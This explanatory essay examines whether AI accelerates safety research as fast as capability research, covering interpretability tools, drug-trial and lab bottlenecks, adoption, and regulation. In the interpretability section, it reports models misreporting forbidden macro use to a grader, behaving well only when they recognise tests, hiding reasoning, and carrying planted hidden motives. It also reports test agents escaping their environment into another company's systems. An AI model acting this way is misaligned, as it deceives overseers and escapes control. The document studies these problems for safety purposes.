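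Chen and colleagues found that giving their agents a human idea to start from did not improve the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, found that people still played a pivotal role in research by AI agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. The agents in that study were creating benchmarks, whereas Chen and colleagues had already chosen the benchmarks for their agents. People may therefore still matter most for deciding what to measure.

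Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a leading model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. The early version had already received some alignment training. Both scores cover only the ten faults, so they can't show how close either version is to being safe.

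The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Harder faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so testing for them would take far longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability. The critic of the research comparison expected the same slowdown for capability research. Whichever field first finds short tests that predict long-term behaviour may be slowed less. Some faults may also be too new or rare to have a benchmark, and then agents have no score to improve.

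Besides fixing known faults, safety researchers have to judge whether an AI has faults they haven't found. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI works with human researchers to align the next. Before building on a new generation, they need a reliable estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming. Even many good benchmark results aren't enough to produce that estimate, because people still have to judge what the tests could have missed. The plan also requires that the first generation isn't scheming.

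AI is also improving at research judgement, which could weaken the distinction between scored and unscored work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Both tests involved choosing between options, though, and proposing a good new concept may be harder.

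### Nobody has measured the two speedups side by side

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research under the same conditions. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI raised productivity equally in safety teams and other teams. They recommended that companies track both, starting with staff surveys and tests of AI on each kind of research. They also suggested that safety might gain less because researchers can't easily tell whether a model has become safer if it hides its misbehaviour.

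METR's survey of 349 technical workers did not report safety and capability research separately. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, but METR thinks this is probably because they know from its earlier trial that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

The experiments don't settle the question either, because they compared AI with different human standards. Claude beat its human competitors on safety tasks, but those competitors had hours or days. The models in Epoch AI's test of capability research fell short of a human method good enough to count as an advance in the field. The difference in results therefore may not mean that AI is better at safety research. A fair comparison would need tasks of similar difficulty, with equal time and computing power. It would also need to measure how much sooner each field solved its important problems, which matters more than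 how many experiments it ran.

### How the cost of safety changes

The "safety tax" is the extra effort developers must spend on safety to build a system of a given ability without disaster. Progress in most technologies does little to change how fast people can do research or reach agreements. AI is different because earlier systems help build later ones, so the order in which AI automates different kinds of research can raise or lower the tax.

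Suppose a company stays safe if it does one unit of safety research for every four units of capability research. With 100 equally productive researchers, it needs 20 on safety. If AI makes the capability researchers four times as productive and the safety researchers only twice as productive, the company needs about 33 on safety. If it keeps only 20 on safety, it does one unit of safety research for every eight of capability research. If the speedups are reversed, it needs only about 11 safety researchers.

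One account predicts that the tax will be highest when AI is mildly to moderately better than people at research and planning. Earlier systems would have fewer ways to cause a global catastrophe. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, researchers may understand alignment so well that the tax is low. In between, AI may have transformed some fields and barely changed others. Safety research could speed up more than capability research, but capability research has better measurements, and choosing a safe direction may take philosophical judgement that AI is slower to acquire. AI might also help rival companies or countries negotiate, making it easier for all of them to accept a high tax.

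The predicted fall in the tax depends on AI becoming good at questions that people can't test directly, such as whether they would approve of an AI's actions if they fully understood them. A critic of the account gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that a superintelligence trying to do what people wanted would, by default, be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe. The account's author replied that aligning the next system requires a narrower skill, which developers could train by testing AI on questions whose answers they already know.

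### Do the two fields speed each other up?

Safety and capability research use much the same models, code and experiments, so a better coding agent helps both. This limits the gap between their speedups but doesn't make them equal. Suppose AI makes 90% of capability research and 60% of safety research ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, capability research as a whole would become 5.3 times faster and safety research 2.2 times faster.

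Advances in one field also help the other. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety technique that also made models more useful. Better ways of supervising AI often improve its abilities too. More capable models, in turn, do better safety research and give researchers more realistic systems to study. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to train strong ones will help it train AI to judge research that has no clear score.

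frmsaul isn't very worried that a safety benchmark would also speed up capability research, because that field already has so much talent and money that a little more help would change little. Soares is more sceptical of work that helps both fields, even if it helps safety more. Suppose safety research needs ten more years and capability research needs eight. A shared tool that saves safety research two years and capability research one reduces the gap from two years to one. But if the tool speeds up only the easily divided safety work and leaves a ten-year chain of theory untouched, the gap grows to three years.

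## Is understanding of AI models falling behind their abilities?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs, is one of the few areas of safety research with a public deadline. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Programmers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't look up why it did something. Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan that would find most of a model's problems, including any tendency to deceive people or seek power.

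Amodei bet that interpretability would be able to scan models for problems within five to ten years, but thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. Even if the scan took only five years and the AI didn't arrive until the end of 2027, interpretability would have to progress nearly twice as fast as he expected for the scan to come first. Anthropic nevertheless set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

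Anthropic has not reached that goal, though it has another year if "by 2027" means by the end of 2027. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. By then, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) described this as a real reversal.

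One reason for the team's shift was that models were becoming more capable. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve, the easiest way to check them may become less reliable, which makes it more urgent to read their internals.

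Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering of models still felt "far out of reach" and that progress towards it had disappointed them.

### How a tool turns a model's activity into text

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer to the next. People can't read activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes them in words. The tool uses three copies of the same model: the one under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor.

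1. The researchers give the model under study some text and record its activation at one token (a word or part of a word), usually about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The verbaliser receives these numbers in place of a word in its instructions and writes a description of them, up to about 500 tokens long.
3. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
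4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

These steps don't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. Without this preparation, some early versions produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

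The tool has helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that its training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and later found such data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although nothing the model wrote mentioned one.

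The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. A reader can check those against the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and test them by other means. For example, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added them to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

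Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false statements in the autoencoders' descriptions by having an AI judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they did it only briefly at the end.

### What would count as progress?

Researchers can compare the capability of models released years apart using time horizons or an index of test scores, but interpretability has no accepted measure of how much of a model people understand.

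One possible measure of understanding is the number of concepts that researchers have identified in a model. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder finds combinations of neurons with clearer meanings, called features. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3 percent of them. The total is a guess, though, and a few of the missing concepts could matter more than all the rest.

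Researchers can also replace a model's activations with the tool's version of them and see how much worse the model performs. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that doing this at a single layer with the best sparse autoencoders left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that weights every increase in prediction error equally. This made the damage look smaller, because a given increase means a much greater loss of ability in a good model than in a poor one. At the end of 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that the errors would go away. They also doubted that smaller errors meant much, because nobody knew how small an error had to be for the tool to be useful. They did not repeat Bushnaq's calculation, so the two reports can't be compared to show a trend.

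Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure something similar, called the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the reconstruction / error from always guessing the average activation).

A score of 0 means the description doesn't help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Training raised the score from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. This improvement was in one tool during its own training, at one layer of a model, so it doesn't show how the field has progressed over the years.

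A high score can also mislead, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple classifiers were better than the descriptions at sorting the same activations into categories. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on two of their tests fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving.

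Another possible measure is how many hours people need to explain one of a model's outputs. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers were still manually tracing circuits, the chains of features that lead to an output. They had found a small number of the millions that Amodei expected to exist. AI now writes many of the explanations, but nobody appears to have published how many hours people needed to explain comparable outputs at two different dates.

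Reading and checking the explanations still takes time. A 500-token description is about 375 words, which takes a minute and a half to read at 250 words a minute. Reading one for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 250 hours. Another AI could summarise them, but then people would have to trust the summary. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have not learned anything. A fall in hours per explanation would count as progress only if the explanations also passed tests that explanations of a random network would fail.

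The measure most relevant to safety is how often investigators find a flaw planted in a model. Amodei described a 2025 experiment in which several teams searched for such a flaw. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. A similar test in May 2026 used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. All of them came from a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI investigator with the text tool identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools.

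The two results can't show whether detection improved between 2025 and 2026, because success in the earlier work depended on access to the training data and the later investigators were AI agents. Methods also differ in what they detect. An abstract from MATS, a research training programme, describes one that compares a model before and after additional training. It finds more than a third of planted biases, but finding biases is a different task from identifying a hidden motive.

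Even a rising success rate on Haiku 3.5 would not show that interpretability was keeping up, because Haiku 3.5 was far behind the leading models by 2026. A better test would be to plant comparable flaws in each new leading model and give investigators the same amount of time to find them. If their success rate held steady across generations, detection would be keeping pace with capability.

### Does interpretability improve as models do?

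AI can speed up interpretability more directly than most other safety research, because the model that writes the explanations can improve along with the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined three Claude models. The tool for the most capable one, Opus 4.6, did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained the right information, although it reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two tools. The models differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

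A model may not need to be as large as the model it explains. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that a small model could describe the activations of larger ones better than tools built from the larger models. Researchers can also reuse a tool when a model changes slightly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing tools to twelve retrained models that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The tools' descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of the positions examined.

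The amount of computation the tools need may limit their use. The verbaliser is about as large as the model it describes and writes up to 500 tokens about each activation, so describing every token takes up to about 500 times as much computation as the model needs to generate the text. Cheaper computing power doesn't reduce this ratio, because it lowers the cost of both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents that work for hours can easily exceed that.

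Bazzani and Mossing reduced the work needed by averaging activations over several tokens before describing them. With 64 tokens at a time, the ratio falls from 500 to about 8. But averaging can hide a signal that appears only briefly. In their tests, it made secret words harder to recover, though it made signs that a model internally represented facts as invented easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

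Tests of interpretability tools also become less useful as models become more capable. Bazzani and Mossing had a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, judge a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, so the descriptions must have contained information it couldn't otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8 judged these so much better from the text alone that the same test could reveal little about a tool for reading its activations. Researchers will have to keep finding information that the latest models encode but can't report.

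Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Without interpretability, Anthropic might have wrongly concluded that the model was better behaved.

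The text tool has also found signs that models suspect they are being tested without saying so. These signs appeared in 16 percent of Opus 4.6's attempts at a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They appeared in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test, and the tool can miss suspicion even when a model states it openly.

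Interpretability tools also have to be ready when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the published reports on the incident mention no attempt to read the models' internals. The investigators relied mainly on what the agents had written.

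### Full understanding or reliable detection?

Safety may not require anyone to understand a whole model. Researchers weakened Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested using only the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, while knowing very little about how the rest of the model worked. If detecting particular problems is enough, interpretability researchers have much less to work out before powerful AI arrives, and some of their tools are already useful.

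It is harder to show that a model has no serious problem than to show that it has one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden motive, and an audit would detect such a motive 15 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 17.5 percent. The same result from an audit with a 95 percent detection rate would lower it to about 1.2 percent.

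Repeating a weak audit helps only if the audits miss different things. If each audit has a 15 percent chance of finding the motive, at least one of ten independent audits would find it about 80 percent of the time. But ten runs of the same tool may all fail for the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor (a hidden instruction to misbehave when a certain signal appears). A tool that uses a copy of the model to write descriptions might then miss the trigger every time.

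Developers can plant flaws in a model to estimate how often an audit misses flaws of those kinds. They have to assume that the estimate still holds for unfamiliar problems in a more capable model. A full account of the model's mechanisms could remove the need for that assumption, but Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's teams have both moved away from that goal.

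## Do physical experiments set a speed limit?

Interpretability researchers study software, so they can repeat an experiment as quickly as their computers allow, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much a very capable AI could speed up work like biology. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists five things that would still limit how fast they could make progress.

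Physical experiments take time because animals have to grow, hardware has to be built, and many experiments have to follow one another. A shortage of data can also limit progress, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a smarter physicist would do little better. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superb AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today, and no AI can break the laws of physics. Human rules and habits also slow things down. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.

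Amodei thinks physical laws are the only absolute limits. Over time, AI might develop cell experiments that replace slower animal experiments, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve clinical trials. So he expects the other limits to slow progress a lot at first, then less as intelligence "routes around" them. An argument that relies on slow experiments therefore needs an estimate of how long they will stay slow.

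Amodei predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

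The CRISPR example relies on hindsight. Bacteria have many other unusual features, and a biologist in 1990 would have had to guess which one to pursue and then test the guess in a laboratory. AI could make better guesses, but Amodei's tenfold figure is a personal estimate.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in ten. Both are a hundredfold speedup, but the second leaves ten times as long to wait for experiments. If a discovery needs 20 rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes a month, it takes 20 months however many AIs work on it. No such discovery could be completed in one year, but six could be made in sequence over ten years, with many others in parallel.

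A reader replying in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* found this too cautious and couldn't see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks were unavoidable. That is a fair objection to treating the limits as permanent, but it doesn't address how soon anyone will get around them, which is what matters in a race.

### How much faster could drug development go?

Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to figures that Bilodeau (2026) cites in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Researchers find a candidate and test it in cells and animals. Companies then test it on people in three phases before regulators decide whether to approve it. The table uses typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

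| Stage | Typical duration | Drugs that move on | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, cell and animal tests | Often years | | Probably, for finding candidates |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70% | No sign yet, though more AI drugs pass |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33% | No sign yet |
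| Phase 3: large comparison, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Too few AI drugs to tell |
| FDA review | Varies | | No AI-discovered drug approved by October 2026 |

AI has become good at finding drug candidates, which should save time in the first stage of development. But *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports on a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI-derived drugs run into the same trouble as other drugs in Phase 2, when companies have to show that a drug works in a large and varied group of patients. Bilodeau reports that AI-derived drugs tend to do better than traditional ones in Phase 1, but that this advantage may not last. Verge Genomics found a candidate for the nerve disease ALS with AI's help, but the drug never got beyond an early trial.

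The AI drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. People dispute whether to call it an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Approval would show that such methods can yield a working drug, but not how many years AI had saved.

By Amdahl's law, the stages that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can shorten drug development. Suppose a drug takes the full 15 years, with seven for discovery and animal tests, one, two and four for the three phases of clinical trials, and one for the FDA's review. (The trial lengths are at or above the top of the FDA's typical ranges, and the figures for the first stage and the review are assumptions.) If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the total falls to 8.7 years, a speedup of 1.7. Even if the first stage took no time, the speedup would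 be only 1.9.

Suppose recruitment, contracts and paperwork take up three of the seven years of trials. Halving those three years and the one-year review would save another two years and raise the speedup to 2.2. Making discovery a hundred times faster instead of ten times would save less than eight months.

AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. At the FDA's typical rates, only about 6 percent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases. If twice as many passed Phase 2 and the other rates stayed the same, about 12 percent would. Companies would get twice as many useful drugs from the same number of candidates without shortening any trial.

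### Which waits can people shorten?

Much of the time in a trial has little to do with biology. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that AI may help mainly with statistics and with writing documents for the FDA. He doubted it would help much with the harder work of opening hundreds or thousands of trial sites, negotiating with each one and enrolling patients. That is one investor's expectation, and hospitals could in principle sign contracts faster, since biology doesn't set how long that takes.

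Covid vaccines showed how much companies and regulators can speed up this work. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and argues that about two months would have been enough. The vaccines worked very well, which made them easier to assess. He thinks much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, since researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance.

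In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a weak drug needs 1,600 patients, one with twice the effect needs 400. At 50 recruits a month, recruitment takes 32 months for the weak drug and eight for the stronger one. AI could therefore shorten trials by designing better drugs, even if hospital paperwork took just as long.

Other waits depend on how long a disease takes to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

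The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The screening may have missed these cancers, and nobody can count them until they appear.

Some of the trial's results came much sooner. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the researchers knew by 2023 that AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. But finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

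The full results appeared in January 2026, 57 months after the first woman joined. Enrolment took about 20 months, the wait after the last women joined took 24, and publication took another 13. If the researchers had enrolled everyone in a day and published as soon as the wait was over, the trial would still have taken 24 months, so the greatest possible speedup was about 2.4 times. Enrolling ten times as many women would have made the count more precise without making the cancers appear sooner.

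After the wait, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer describes this as a 12 percent reduction, but the result is compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and they did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

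By then, the evidence was about AI-supported screening from 2021 and 2022. If developers replace their software every year, a trial like this one will always assess an old version. Hospitals then have to assume that the new version is at least as good, or rely on something they can measure sooner, such as the number of cancers found at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI.

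### Can simulation, parallel experiments and robots loosen the limit?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow progress, but still think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They point out that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one, so it could be fast even if medicine stood still. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that technology as a whole will speed up, but it doesn't show that a particular vaccine will arrive sooner.

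Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that MacAskill and Moorhouse say would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. AlphaFold could learn from a large collection of structures that people had already measured. Data on how drugs affect living cells are much messier. The chemist and writer Derek Lowe, whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, says that nobody knows how to clean up such data for AI, or even whether it is possible. The areas where people most need simulation may therefore be the last to get it, unless somebody first runs experiments to get better data.

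Running experiments in parallel saves time when they don't depend on each other. Suppose a team wants to test 1,000 compounds and each test takes two weeks. At ten compounds a round, the work takes nearly four years, but with enough equipment the team could test them all in two weeks. If the team instead has to improve one compound over ten rounds, each building on the last, the work takes 20 weeks however much equipment it has. AI could still help by planning each round so well that the team needs only five rounds.

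Automated laboratories, where robots carry out the experiments, mainly add working hours. A robot that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician on a 40-hour week. If the job is moving liquids between tubes, that could mean a fourfold speedup. Cells that need three days to grow still need three days, although the robot can tend them overnight. Amodei expects AI to direct such robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to run more experiments under AI's guidance until robots take over. These are predictions, and neither work measures how much automation has sped up a whole research project.

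MacAskill and Moorhouse also include the delays in their estimate. They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would take about a thousandfold increase in research effort if only thinking mattered, and they multiply this by ten to account for experiments and equipment, which makes it about ten-thousandfold. Even in their cautious scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold, a thousand times the required increase.

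The factor of ten behind that apparently safe margin is a guess, and the margin also assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. That assumption is false if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below 1. In that case, progress depends on how fast people can build laboratories and robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong incentives to build them, so the dispute is largely about how long construction takes.

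### Slow laboratory work as a brake on misuse

Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would face many of the same delays as a drug company. AI can explain a procedure in seconds, but the physical work would still slow the person down, because they have to keep cells alive and handle small volumes of liquid accurately.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. They worked alone on five tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless one.

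Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells. In that task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

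So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold advantage for beginners in mid-2025 and weak evidence against a twofold one. The difficulty of laboratory work also didn't stop every beginner. A few novices succeeded with the internet alone, though they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to join the steps into one project.

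The result is also dated, because most of the models came out before July 2025. If the time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months since the trial ended, it has grown between 5- and 16-fold. Time horizons measure performance on software and research tasks and can't be converted into laboratory skill, but that much growth would make the old result a poor guide to current models. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors with DNA sequences, which were one of the main weaknesses in their trial. People are also getting better at using AI, and automated laboratories could do some of the manual work for them. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

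### Do people and organisations adapt any faster?

A drug that passes every trial still has to reach patients, and doctors have to learn how to use it. Because of delays like these, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the whole economy slowly, as they argue in *AI as Normal Technology*. *Lab vs. Life* explains that they also think AI advances through a back-and-forth between research and real-world use. If so, slow adoption delays better AI as well as its effects. Someone who expects a company to build superintelligence inside its own laboratory would reject the idea that better AI has to wait for adoption.

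Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't bottlenecks. Earlier technology has already made many of the easy steps fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the slow ones from speeding up. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Another of their examples, recounted in *Prospect* magazine, is AI tools for predicting sepsis that often failed when hospitals started using them.

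Consumers have taken up AI much faster than this might suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI had reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88 percent of organisations used AI. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households, and the telephone took about six. It also found that adoption times had been falling for many technologies, so AI may be continuing an older trend.

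Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a technology, or trying it, is different from changing how one works. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but many used it for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures are from 2025 or earlier. Use of the reasoning models rose sharply when OpenAI began choosing the model automatically, so a change in the product removed a delay that had looked like slow human learning.

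Productivity figures fit the slower account better. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years. If AI had already transformed most workplaces, we would expect faster growth.

But that figure could easily include a modest effect from AI. Suppose people use AI for 5 percent of their working hours and it makes that work 1.5 times as fast. Output per hour would rise by 1.7 percent in total, or less than one percentage point a year if the change takes two years. Ordinary economic fluctuations could make a gain that small hard to detect. The figures are therefore evidence against a sudden transformation before late 2026, but we can't tell from them whether a gradual one has begun.

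According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such assistants now exist. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's assistant in a month and a half. But by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, opening an account is not the same as relying on an assistant every day, and the number of accounts doesn't show how well the assistant works.

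Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they expect outside bottlenecks to remain even then. A company that uses its own model for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals, households or air traffic controllers to change.

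## Can laws and regulators keep up with AI?

A law can make an AI company wait when nothing else does, but lawmakers may take years to pass one. Gary Marchant, a law professor quoted in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), uses the term "pacing problem" for technology moving faster than the people who make rules for it. The writer Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives two basic remedies, slowing science down or making the legal system better at adapting.

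Regulating too early can also go wrong. In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't know enough about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they do, so many people and companies depend on it that changing it is hard. The American Academy of Actuaries calls the first half of the dilemma the "information problem". Regulators who hurry may waste effort on a technology that fails, or write rules that are too strict or too loose.

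Faster technology makes the dilemma worse. Suppose regulators need a year to understand a new risk and three years to make a rule, and the technology becomes hard to change after five years. They finish with a year to spare. If the technology spreads twice as fast, it becomes hard to change after two and a half years, and regulators working at the same speed finish a year and a half too late.

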